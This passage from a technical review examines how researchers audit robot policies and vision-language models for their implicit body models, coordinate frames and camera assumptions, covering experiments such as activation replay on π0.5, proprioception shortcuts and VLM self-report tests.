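In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) looked for the lasting part of the self-model in a different way. A robot's body stays the same while its tasks change, so they reasoned that if a network learns several tasks in turn, the part that represents the body should change less than the part that handles the current task.

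The robot was a simulated quadruped with eight motorized joints, and its policy was a small network with two layers of 150 neurons. The network learned to walk, then to turn on the spot, then to hop, and then repeated the cycle. Training on each behaviour started from the weights left by the previous one. For comparison, other networks learned only to walk, for the same number of training phases.

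The analysis used one fixed set of robot states for all the networks:

1. The software recorded each neuron's response to every state.
2. It linked two neurons if the cosine similarity of their responses was at least 0.70, ignoring the sign.
3. Neurons connected by links formed a group, and the researchers called the largest group in each layer the "self".
4. The software matched each neuron with its most similar counterpart in the network for the next behaviour, using each counterpart only once.
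5. It gave each neuron a persistence score, which is the average of two similarities. One compares the neuron's own responses before and after the switch, and the other compares which neurons it is active with.

If those two similarities are 0.9 and 0.8, the persistence is 0.85 and the neuron has changed by 15%. Over 916 switches between behaviours, the neurons in the largest group changed by 16.9 percentage points less on average than the others. In the first layer, the largest group grew to about 80 neurons and then levelled off. In the networks trained only to walk, the largest groups stayed small, and in the first layer they were hardly more stable than the rest.

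The pattern appeared in all ten training runs and with several other network sizes and designs. The gap varied little across the switches, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The paper's reported odds of a chance result, about one in 10⁵⁹⁵⁵, should not be taken literally because the significance test treats the 916 switches as independent, although they came from ten runs in which each network started from the previous one.

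The software picks the "self" group of neurons by size and measures its stability afterwards, so stability isn't built into the definition of the "self". But the group's size may still affect its stability score. A neuron in a large group has many others that respond in a similar way, so the matching step is more likely to find it a good counterpart, even if its own role has changed. The networks that only walked don't rule this out, because even their largest groups were small. Comparing groups of equal size would be a better control.

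Neurons in the same group can also have different functions. Suppose the responses of three neurons are represented as arrows at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The first and second have a similarity of 0.77, as do the second and third, so all three join one group. But the first and third have a similarity of only 0.17.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues interpret the stable group of neurons as a reusable representation of the body and its dynamics, but it may reflect other things that stayed the same. The robot was always on flat ground, with the same gravity and friction, and the network always received its sensor readings in the same format. Neurons that respond to the direction of gravity would be useful for walking, turning and hopping, and would also be stable. The networks trained only to walk controlled the same body without a large stable group, so a network evidently does not need one to move this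 robot.

Nobody read a joint angle or a leg length out of the group of neurons, and the paper leaves switching off specific neurons to see what fails (targeted ablation) to future work. A direct test would be to lengthen the robot's legs while keeping the task the same. If the group represents the body, it should change more than the other neurons. The physical robot in the study doesn't provide evidence on this question, because it replayed joint angles recorded in simulation and the network was not controlling it.

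### Searching without a list of quantities

A probe can only find what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a method for discovering quantities without naming them in advance. It is a small network that converts an activation h into a much longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

z = encode(h), rebuilt h = decode(z)

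Because only a few of a sparse autoencoder's features are active at once, researchers hope each will stand for something a person can recognize. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on OpenVLA and π0.5. For OpenVLA, they turned each list of 4,096 activations into 32,768 features, with about 64 active at a time.

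One check is to replace the policy's activations with the rebuilt ones and see whether the robot can still do its tasks. The table gives average success rates in simulation.

| Where the rebuilt activations went | Variation preserved | Normal success | Success with rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 16 | 99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
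| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder preserved 99.9% of the variation in the activations, yet the robot failed every task. Failed runs typically ended with the arm almost motionless. The researchers attribute the failures to how OpenVLA chooses each part of an action from 256 fixed steps. A small error can select the wrong step, and the mistakes add up as the robot moves. The features in such a layer might look sensible to a person while leaving out something the robot needs.

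Jin and colleagues used the path of the robot's hand to decide which features to examine. Their software found key points along the path and grouped similar ones into events, such as approaching or releasing an object. It then looked for features that spiked or switched on or off at those moments. Scaling individual features chosen this way reduced OpenVLA's success rate. In π0.5, single edits to the vision-language part did very little, while edits to the action expert made the policy fail almost regardless of how the features were chosen. The researchers acknowledge that these edits cannot cleanly isolate what causes what.

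These features concern moments in a task. None of them represents a joint angle or a link length, and the selection method would probably miss one that did, because it picks features that spike at events. A feature that followed the elbow angle smoothly through a whole movement would not spike, and a feature for the forearm's length would not change at all. Other studies have chosen features differently. According to Jin and colleagues, Swann and colleagues sorted features into general and memorized ones, and Khan and colleagues looked for features that steer the robot towards a particular action.

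An autoencoder could also miss body state that lies along a curve, such as the open arc for MolmoBot's wrist angle. Each of its features corresponds to a single direction in the activations, and a curve does not fit along one direction. The autoencoder might split the wrist angle into several features, each active over part of the range, and a person looking at any one of them might not recognize a joint. The MolmoBot researchers suggest using their labelled shapes to test methods of this kind. A good method should recover the whole arc from the activations without access to the wrist angle.

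## Which coordinate frame and camera position does a trained policy assume?

To reach for a cup, a robot has to turn the cup's position in a camera image into an arm movement. A conventional controller does this with a frame tree and a camera position from hand-eye calibration, both of which an engineer can read, but a VLA may have neither. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes π0.5 as outputting seven numbers for each step: three for a shift, three for a rotation and one for the gripper. These numbers don't identify the x axis or where the camera was during training. Some of that information is in the code around the network, and the rest is only in the weights.

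### Three ways to write the same movement

Suppose a hand is 0.40 m along the x axis, and a demonstration takes it to 0.41, 0.42 and then 0.43 m. Nava, Montesinos and colleagues (2025), in *mimic-one*, distinguish three formats for recording such a movement:

| Format | Starting point for each number | Numbers, in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | A fixed origin | 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 |
| Delta | The pose just before | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
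| Relative | One base pose for the whole batch | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 |

Many policies output a batch of actions at once (π0.5 outputs 50). A controller that treats relative numbers as deltas adds them up and stops at 0.46 m, 30 mm too far.

The relative format also needs the right base pose. Nava and colleagues use the hand's last measured pose. If a programmer instead uses the first commanded position, 0.41 m, which the hand has not reached yet, the training data contain offsets of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 m. When the policy runs, the robot adds these to its measured pose of 0.40 m and ends at 0.42 m, 10 mm short of the intended 0.43 m. In a test with a humanoid hand picking up bread, the full method succeeded 93.3% of the time. Five altered versions, including one with absolute actions and one with the wrong base pose, succeeded between 5.0% and 56.7% of the time.

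The direction of the axes is a separate choice. With the two-link arm's elbow at 90 degrees, the forearm points along the base's y axis. A command of "20 mm along x" then moves the tip along the forearm in hand coordinates, but at right angles to it in base coordinates. A policy could also give the shift in camera coordinates. The software would then need the camera's recorded orientation to convert the shift before moving the arm, so at least one fact about the camera would still be stored as a number that a person can correct.

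### What the code shows

An auditor can settle many of these questions without running the robot.

| Convention | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Absolute, delta or relative actions | The code that prepares the training data and the code that sends commands to the arm |
| Axes of the actions | The controller's interface |
| Joint or hand readings, and their frame | The code that prepares the policy's inputs |
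| Camera positions during training | Calibration records, if anyone kept them, or else the training images |
| How a place in the image corresponds to a movement | Only the weights |

Policies differ in whether and how they receive the robot's readings of its own state. *Think Proprioceptively* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists several designs. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, passes the readings to the part that generates actions. π0.5 turns them into text for its vision-language part, and the VLA CogACT takes no readings at all.

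Readings called "proprioception" can depend on a coordinate frame outside the robot. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives π0.5 a state of 16 numbers: seven for the hand's pose relative to the robot's base, two for the gripper, and seven for the pose of the robot's mobile base in the room. The paper points out that a benefit from these readings can't be attributed purely to internal feedback, because they also include the robot's location.

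Two robots can also use different frames for the same reading. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) moved a shirt-folding policy from a pair of arms that measured hand positions from the table to a two-armed robot that measured them from its own body. After 5,000 steps of further training, the version that received these readings succeeded in 33% of trials and the version without them in 70%. After 10,000 steps, the rates were 77% and 97%. The change of frame would have been easy to see in the code, but the network had to learn it from 100 new demonstrations.

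### A camera turned by 3 degrees

Suppose a fixed camera points straight at a screw 0.8 m away, and someone knocks the camera so that it turns 3 degrees to the left. The screw now appears 3 degrees to the right of the image's centre. If the policy still assumes the old view, its error is

0.8 m × tan 3° = 0.042 m

The hand therefore goes 42 mm too far to the right. In a 320-pixel-wide image that covers 60 degrees, the screw moves by only about 15 pixels, which a person could easily overlook.

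Whether the hand misses by 42 mm depends on how the policy locates the hand. If the gripper is in the same image, it shifts by about as much as the screw does, so a policy that compares the two can still bring them together. But if the policy gets the hand's position from joint readings, the knock shifts only the screw's apparent position, and the mismatch remains. A turned wrist camera causes less error near the end of a reach, because the same 3 degrees that produce an error of 42 mm at 0.8 m produce one of 5 mm at 0.1 m, and the policy can correct itself on the way.

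A VLA has no explicit camera pose to recalibrate, so if the camera turns, an engineer has to turn it back, use software to shift the image to approximate the old view, or train the policy on images from the new view.

Grant and colleagues ran a much cruder test by mirroring the camera images, and every model they tested failed every time. Any policy that has learned which side of the image is left can be expected to fail this test, and the result doesn't show how a policy would respond to a 3-degree turn. Results with rotated and cropped images depended on the task.

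Grant and colleagues recommend running benchmarks such as LIBERO-Plus, which tests policies under altered conditions in simulation, before deploying a VLA. If a moved camera makes a policy fail, an auditor needs the size and direction of each miss as well as the success rate, because they help show whether the policy assumed the old view or failed because the image was unfamiliar.

### Replaying one task in another scene

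Grant and colleagues also tried to find out, from inside the network, whether a policy heads for objects or for remembered places. They used several VLAs and LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. For π0.5, the main experiment had three steps:

1. The software recorded the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers while the robot completed one task.
2. The researchers put the robot in a different scene, with the instruction for that scene.
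3. At every time step, the software replaced the live activations in those two layers with the recorded ones.

The cameras still showed the new scene. To score a step, the software compared the direction of the resulting action with the old task's action and with the new task's normal action:

Δ = cos(action, old task) − cos(action, new task)

A positive Δ means the action was closer to the old task. The main score leaves out near-ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05.

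| Model | Episodes | Followed old task, ties left out | Followed old task, ties counted | Completed new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The result for π0.5 hardly changes when ties are counted. Comparisons between models are much less reliable, because the scores with ties counted for X-VLA and GR00T come from fewer episodes and use the direction of the hand's velocity instead of the action. SmolVLA's score also varied, from 78.6% when the activations went into its action expert to 25.6% when they went into its vision-language part.

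The content of the recording mattered. When the researchers replaced π0.5's activations with random numbers of the same overall size, 45.5% of 200 episodes were closer to the old task, about what chance would give. An equal blend of recorded and live activations redirected 34 of 35 episodes, while a blend with one quarter recorded redirected only 4.

However, an episode can count as "followed the old task" even if the robot doesn't retrace the original path. In one test, the researchers shuffled the recorded time steps, which made retracing the path impossible, yet 87% of the 54 episodes still counted as following the old task. A separate comparison of the hand's whole path is more convincing. The path was closer to the old task in 87.0% of 338 episodes, although this fell to 45.8% of 24 episodes of the longest tasks.

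### The same test on a real arm

For the physical test, Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on a UR10e arm, using 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without interference, the policy succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They then swapped activations between two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl.

Replaying the block-stacking activations made the arm stack blocks in all 26 trials, although the instruction was to move the toy. Replaying the toy activations made it move the toy instead of stacking blocks in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy first but failed to grasp it. Without a replay, the arm never did the wrong task.

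The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper on the wrong block or on nothing, and opened it there. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong colour order.

The researchers infer from these results that π0.5 has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", tied to absolute positions in the workspace. The arm went to the object's old position, even though the cameras showed that the object had moved. They also cite results obtained without replay. In LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the objects in the LIBERO tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. When the researchers changed the object's name in the instruction but kept the scene the same, they found no significant change in where the hand ended up.

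### Other explanations for the replay

The most serious problem is how close the replay is to the output. π0.5 starts each batch of actions from random noise and corrects it in ten steps. Replacing the last two layers fixes those corrections, so the result is

final action = recorded action + new noise − recorded noise

The researchers used new noise in the main simulated runs but reused the recorded noise on the real arm. When they reused it in simulation, the network's output matched the recorded action exactly. The 50 runs with a moved object were therefore probably close to a replay of the arm's recorded commands, which would send the gripper to the old position even if the policy normally located objects perfectly.

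Without replayed activations and with the matching instruction, the real arm reached for the moved object. The paper concludes from this that the fixed coordinates belong to the replayed activations. The test therefore doesn't show that the trained policy normally ignores where objects are.

The recorded actions also don't have to contain absolute positions. In the simulations, π0.5 outputs shifts, and the same series of shifts takes the hand to the same place if it starts from the same pose. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinates may instead be relative to the scene and happen to line up with the old task. They suggest moving the whole simulated world to tell the two cases apart, but did not try it.

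A better experiment would replay an earlier layer, so that later layers could still use the new images. Suppose the researchers also started the hand 100 mm to the left of its recorded start and moved the object 120 mm to the right. The explanations would then predict different end points:

| What the replayed activations contain | Where the hand should end up |
|---|---|
| A position in the base frame | At the recorded position |
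| A movement from the current hand pose | 100 mm to the left of it |
| A position relative to the visible object | 120 mm to the right of it |

The LIBERO-PRO scores don't depend on the replay, so they are better evidence that π0.5 relies on familiar layouts. But they don't show which coordinate frame the policy uses, because a policy could also fail on a moved object if it had trouble recognizing the new view.

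### When joint readings become a shortcut

Zhao, Lu and colleagues offer clearer evidence about coordinate frames because they changed a policy's inputs by known amounts. They trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height. The policy's actions were movements relative to the current hand pose. The results table gives the number of successes out of 30.

| Policy | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
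|---|---|---|---|
| With readings | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| With readings shifted by the change in table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| With random noise of up to 5 cm in the height reading | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Without readings | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without readings, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row is the most informative. At the 72 cm table, the hand's height reading is 8 cm lower than in training at the same point in the task. Adding 8 cm to the reading made the policy work again, even though the table and the camera images stayed the same. The policy's movements evidently depended on absolute heights measured by the robot.

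Removing the readings helped only with the right kind of action. With the wide-angle cameras and no readings, four versions all succeeded every time in the trained layout:

| Actions | New table heights | Moved pen holder |
|---|---|---|
| Hand movement from the current pose | 98% | 58% |
| Absolute hand pose | 0% | 0% |
| Change in joint angles | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute joint angles | 0% | 0% |

Changes in joint angles fail because their effect depends on posture. The same small turn of the two-link arm's elbow moves the tip in the negative x direction when the elbow is at 90 degrees, but in the positive y direction when the arm is straight. A wrist camera can show the same view of the pen in both postures, so a policy without joint readings can't tell them apart.

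The group also moved the robot itself, shifting one or both arms sideways by 15 cm in the shirt-folding task. The policy with readings succeeded in 18% of trials and the one without them in 83%.

A fixed camera can also limit a policy to one layout. In an overhead camera's image, raising the table by 20 cm looks the same as lowering the camera and the robot together by that amount. At a table height of 100 cm, the policy without readings failed every time with the overhead camera and succeeded every time with only the wrist cameras. When the pen holder moved by 20 cm, the success rate was 0% with the overhead camera and 80% with only the wrist cameras.

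These experiments favoured policies without readings in one respect, because the group deliberately kept the table height fixed in the demonstrations, which made a height reading a reliable shortcut during training. But varying the height from 75 to 84 cm in the demonstrations did not help much. The policy with readings still succeeded in only 12% of trials at 72 and 90 cm. Zhao, Lu and colleagues also report drawbacks to dropping the readings. A vision-only policy may need more training after someone moves the robot and table to a new background, and an idle second arm sometimes moves unexpectedly.

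### When joint readings help

Zhao, Chen and colleagues compared five ways of giving π0.5 its readings on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. Without readings, the policy succeeded in 54.6% of attempts. With them, it averaged between 55.7% and 57.7%, depending on the method. Only the best method, which turned the readings into text, had a gain whose 95% interval excluded zero (0.2 to 6.1 percentage points).

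The benefit was larger when the policy also received earlier readings. On 20 multi-stage tasks, the policy succeeded 28.4% of the time without readings, 28.2% when the action expert received only the current reading, and 39.0% when it received eight consecutive readings. Repeating the current reading eight times gave 30.8%, so most of the gain came from how the readings changed over time. Much longer histories reduced performance, especially for knobs and switches.

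Wang and colleagues found partly different results. They kept the rest of the policy fixed and tested it in CALVIN, a simulated set of tasks in which the robot must complete several instructions in a row. Passing the readings to the action part worked no better than leaving them out. Converting them with a small network and adding them to the vision-language part made the policy worse, but giving them to that part as vocabulary tokens helped.

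Zhao, Chen and colleagues also converted readings with a small network and added them to the vision-language part, but their policy's success rate on the multi-stage tasks rose from 28.4% to 34.4%. The two studies used different policies and tasks, and most of Zhao, Chen and colleagues' comparisons come from a single training run, so neither result is enough to support a general rule about where readings should enter the policy.

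The 2025 and 2026 findings are easier to reconcile because readings can help a robot track its movement in familiar conditions and still mislead it when the table or the robot's base moves. In the 2025 study, policies also performed almost equally well with and without readings on standard LIBERO tasks, with average success rates of 93.8% and 94.5% respectively. The kitchen study measured average performance across tasks and did not isolate the effect of moving the table or camera.

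Readings can also mislead a policy when nothing has moved. Zhao, Chen and colleagues cite work in which a policy continued to the end of its task after a visible failure because its readings suggested normal progress. An auditor can test for this by removing the object halfway through a grasp. A policy that follows its readings will still move the empty gripper to the box.

### What an auditor can learn from outside the network

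Some of the most useful tests require access only to the robot or the policy's inputs. The auditor changes one thing by a known amount and compares the resulting error with the predicted error.

| Change | Access needed | Result that would reveal the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a fixed camera 3° to the left | The robot | The hand goes about 42 mm too far right at 0.8 m |
| Start the hand 100 mm further left | The robot | The hand ends up 100 mm too far left, so the policy is repeating a movement |
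| Add 20 mm to the height reading | The policy's inputs | The hand stops 20 mm too low, so the policy relies on the reading |

The auditor should repeat each test with the change reversed. If the miss also reverses, the policy is probably using the frame being tested. If the arm freezes or wanders, the auditor has learned only that the policy can't handle the change. A miss may be easiest to see early in the reach, before the policy uses camera feedback to correct it.

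Behaviour can't show whether a policy lacks a piece of information or has it and doesn't use it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked four policies for a different object in a familiar simulated scene. In 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, the robot still went for the object named in the original instruction, yet linear probes could read the newly requested object from the policies' activations. A policy that misses after a camera turn might likewise contain a correct estimate of the new view that has no effect on the arm.

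Finding an estimate of the camera's angle inside the policy would take a probe, and showing that the policy uses it would take an edit like the one to MolmoBot's wrist angle. An edit just before the output can move the arm even if the policy has no such estimate, so it would be more useful to change the estimate by 3 degrees earlier in the network while keeping the images the same. If the policy uses the estimate, the hand should miss a target 0.8 m from the camera by about 42 mm.

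## Can a language model describe the robot body it controls?

Some recent robots are controlled by a general vision-language model (VLM), like those behind commercial chatbots, instead of a policy trained on robot data. The VLM uses camera images to choose the next movement, and a conventional controller carries it out. Software called a harness connects the two. It sends the VLM instructions, images and measurements, and turns the VLM's written replies into robot commands.

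This arrangement appeals to auditors because they can ask how long the robot's forearm is and get an answer in plain words. But the answer may be wrong, and even a correct answer may have no effect on the next command the model sends to the robot.

### Where the answer comes from

If the prompt for the two-link arm gives the forearm's length as 0.30 m, and the VLM later gives that length when asked, it may have copied the number. In that case, it would have answered 0.35 m if the prompt had given that length instead. Without the number in the prompt, the VLM could estimate the length from an image or recall the published dimensions of a common robot. It could also use the results of its own actions. If turning the elbow by 0.1 radian moves the tip 30 mm, the forearm must be 0.30 m long.

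A VLM can direct a robot successfully with little knowledge of the robot's body. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT Astra to direct a Unitree G1 humanoid around a kitchen it had not seen before. The VLM chose from a library of skills such as "pick", "place" and "open drawer", and each skill returned whether it had worked. The VLM had to choose which hand to use, but the skills controlled the joint movements, so success at tidying the kitchen is not evidence that the VLM has knowledge of the G1's arm length.

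Experience can teach a vision-language model (VLM) about a robot's abilities as well as its dimensions. *Experience is the Best Teacher* (2025) describes a partly hidden ball that a person could pick up but a robot often can't. To help the VLM learn such limits, the paper gives it a memory of the robot's own attempts.

### A partial body model from one recording

The harness in *Know Your Body*, called KnowBody, stores facts about the body outside the VLM, which has to ask for them. The first data come from a single recording of a Franka arm putting bread in a basket. The software doesn't copy the sequence of movements. It compares the wrist camera's images before and after each movement and fits this relation:

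depth × shift in the image = J · movement of the hand

J is a 2×3 matrix calculated from nine fitted coefficients and the point's position in the image. Suppose the camera is aligned with the hand and its view is as wide as the distance to the object. If the hand moves 20 mm to the right, an object 0.5 m away shifts left by 4% of the image's width, and an object 1 m away shifts left by 2%. Because the direction is the same at both distances, the harness can calculate which way to move the hand without knowing how far away the object is.

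The VLM can ask three main kinds of question:

| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| Which way must the hand move to shift something in the wrist image? | The bread recording |
| Where is the working part, such as the tip of a held pen, relative to the target? | Separate measurements of the gripper, and the current grip |
| Can the arm reach this pose, and is there a continuous path to it? | The declared chain of joints, and the current joint angles |

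The recording therefore supplies only part of the body model. People specify the chain of joints, as they do in a URDF file. The model also can't predict how moving the hand in a given direction would change the image if the hand never moved that way during the recording. In that case, the harness is designed to return "unknown".

The replies are easy to read. Each has labelled entries for the result, its coordinate frame, unit, error and sources, along with a status of "supported", "unknown" or "invalid". If a reply puts the pen tip 120 mm below the hand, someone can check that with a ruler. The nine coefficients are harder to interpret because they combine the properties of the lens with the way the camera is mounted, so none of them is the camera's position.

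### Who can correct the model

The VLM that plans the movements cannot rewrite the body model. Other software proposes corrections from measurements, tests them on new interactions and makes them available only in a later episode. Temporary facts are kept in a separate record, which the harness updates during the task. If the pen slips 15 mm in the gripper, the harness updates the record of the grip but not the stored shape of the fingers.

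A correction can also change how earlier observations should be interpreted. Suppose the harness has learned that an apple does not move when the fingertip stops more than 5 mm away from it. In one of the examples supporting this rule, the calculated gap was 10 mm. If a correction adds 8 mm to the finger's estimated length, the gap was actually 2 mm, and the example no longer supports the rule. The harness recalculates the gaps from the original observations and withholds the rule until the rule passes a new test.

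KnowBody uses a separate VLM call to judge whether a task is complete. This call receives the images and measurements but not the planner's report of its success. However, the planner and this check may use the same VLM, so they could misread an image in the same way.

### What KnowBody gained on one arm

The experiment compared KnowBody with the standard harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both used GPT6 to control a Franka Research 3 arm with a two-finger gripper, and each made four attempts at each of four tasks.

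| Task | Successes, standard harness | Successes, KnowBody | Decisions per success, without updates | Decisions at fifth success, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy duck in a box | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 15.3 | 10 |
| Push an apple onto paper | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 20.7 | 9 |
| Write a digit | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 45.3 | 32 |
| Pour water into a bottle | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 67.0 | 48 |

The last two columns are for KnowBody only. The first is an average over the successful attempts in the comparison, when the harness could not keep anything it learned. The second counts the VLM's decisions in one successful attempt per task, from a separate run in which the harness kept its updates.

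KnowBody succeeded in 12 of 16 attempts and the standard harness in 4 of 16, which is a large difference even for so few attempts. But KnowBody also differs from the standard harness in its memory, its prompts and its checks on completion. Without testing a version that lacks only the body model, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from knowing the body. It also can't show how much that knowledge reduced the number of decisions, because the updates include rules about what happens to objects. The results don't include how accurately the model located the pen tip, so they provide little evidence of its accuracy as a self-model.

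### Picking the robot out of two bodies

The G1 study described earlier also tested whether general VLMs could use the robot's joint angles to pick it out of a scene with two bodies. Guessing would be right half the time. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* reports these results:

| Model | Robot and human | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
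| InstructBLIP | 47% | 51% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 63% | 59% |
| The study's trained matcher | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The second column is a better test because a model can choose correctly between a robot and a human by recognizing a robot, without using the joint angles. LLaVA probably relied on appearance, since its advantage disappeared when both bodies were robots.

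GPT-5.5's score of only 43% with a human in the scene is strange, since recognizing the robot would have been enough to answer correctly. The prompt may not have made clear that the model was looking for a robot, but the paper doesn't include the prompts or the number of images each VLM was given. The smallest totals that fit the percentages for GPT-5.5 and Gemini are 151 images with a human and 180 with two robots. If those were the totals, 43% is within the range that guessing would often produce, and the other three scores are somewhat better than guessing.

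These VLMs, as prompted, could not reliably match a list of joint angles to a picture, but the test doesn't rule out that they could learn to. The matcher had trained on thousands of images of this robot, and the VLMs had not. A list of 29 angles is also hard to use without knowing which joint each belongs to, which way that joint turns and what the robot looks like with every joint at zero. A fairer comparison would give the VLMs that information and a few solved examples.

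GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 are no longer the newest models. KnowBody and HomeBody used newer ones, but on household tasks, so their results can't replace a repeat of this test.

### Asking a robot how big it is

In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) connected Gemini 2.0 Flash to a wheeled robot and repeatedly asked the model what it was, how big it was and how it moved. The model received camera images, distances to obstacles, motion readings and its own earlier answers. To try to rule out copying from the prompt, they replaced technical terms with vaguer ones, such as "sources of information" for "sensors".

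| Dimension | Actual | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 541 mm | 240 mm | 56% |
| Width | 581 mm | 340 mm | 41% |
| Height | 225.5 mm | 340 mm | 51% |

Another language model gave these estimates an average score of 3.14 out of 5, using a rubric that rewarded plausible sizes rather than accurate ones. The estimates are plausible for an indoor robot, but a robot that relied on them might try to drive through a 450 mm gap and get stuck. For an audit, the error in millimetres is much more useful than the score.

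The answers about movement have a similar weakness. The researchers cite "Slight positional adjustments to maintain balance and leverage obstacle-avoidance protocols" as an example of good motion inference, but that description would fit a walking robot as well as a wheeled one.

The model first identified itself as a "static sensing unit", then settled on descriptions of a mobile indoor robot, which scored about 4 out of 5. It may have learned this from experience, or it may have guessed from the images and the kind of data it received and then repeated its earlier answers. When the researchers removed the camera images, the model routinely described itself as an inspection drone holding a fixed position, so it evidently could not determine from the motion readings alone that it was on the ground. When they removed the earlier answers instead, the scores jumped between 0 and 5, so some of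 the consistency came from access to those answers.

### Comparing reports with the body's actual position

Researchers can use a simulator to check a vision-language model's (VLM's) reports about its body against exact measurements. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had nine VLMs direct a simulated humanoid through 1,218 tasks in indoor scenes, such as finding a sofa and sitting on it. The prompt stated that the VLM controlled a blue humanoid robot with a first-person camera, and listed skills such as walking, turning and sitting. Every half second, the VLM had to describe what it saw and choose a skill. The simulated body could hit furniture but couldn't lose its balance, so falls did not affect the results.

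The best models' reports about objects were fairly reliable. The target was visible at some point in 69.9% of Gemini 3.1's tasks, and in 64.9% it was visible and the model also reported seeing it. The models were much worse at judging where the body was. Across all nine, the robot found the target but failed to reach it and stop there in 3,706 tasks. The most common mismatches were:

| What the VLM reported or commanded | What the simulator measured | Share of these failures |
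|---|---|---|
| It had arrived | The body was still more than 20 cm from the target | 30% |
| It had not arrived | The body had come within 20 cm | 20% |
| Keep walking forward | An obstacle was blocking the body | 14% |

Even when the robot stopped at a seat, it often sat down in the wrong place. In 58% of its failed attempts to sit, it lowered itself where there was nothing to sit on.

The VLMs received no joint readings or contact signals, and the researchers acknowledge that this explains part of the problem. A contact sensor could have shown that something was blocking the robot's legs. The study therefore tests what VLMs can work out about a body from images and a written history, and is less informative about robots that give them measurements. It does show that an auditor should not accept a VLM's statement "I have reached the sofa" as evidence of where the robot is.

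### Testing whether the words affect the actions

An auditor can find out whether a VLM copies its answers from the prompt by making the prompt and the body disagree. For the two-link arm, the test could look like this:

| Forearm length in the prompt | Actual forearm | Answer if copied | Answer if learned from the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 m | 0.30 m | 0.35 m | 0.30 m |
| 0.30 m | 0.35 m | 0.30 m | 0.35 m |
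| Not given | 0.30 m | None, or a guess | 0.30 m |

The vision-language model (VLM) should be able to move the arm and see the results before it states the arm's length. If it repeats a wrong length from the prompt but its reaches land on target, its answer doesn't match whatever guides its actions. This conclusion holds only if the controller isn't correcting the reaches with its own model of the arm, since that correction would put them on target whatever length the VLM assumed.

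KnowBody allows a more direct test because it records both the body model's replies and the commands that follow. Suppose a reply puts the pen tip 120 mm below the hand. To touch the paper, the VLM should command a hand height of 120 mm. The auditor can then change the reply to 130 mm, leave the pen as it is and see whether the next command is 10 mm higher. If it stays at 120 mm, the VLM is getting the offset from elsewhere, perhaps the images, and the readable body model isn't controlling that movement.

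The VLM's own explanation of why it chose 120 mm is weaker evidence, since it could be plausible but have nothing to do with the choice. Probes could provide another check, but they need the network's activations, which companies that sell VLMs as an online service don't usually share.
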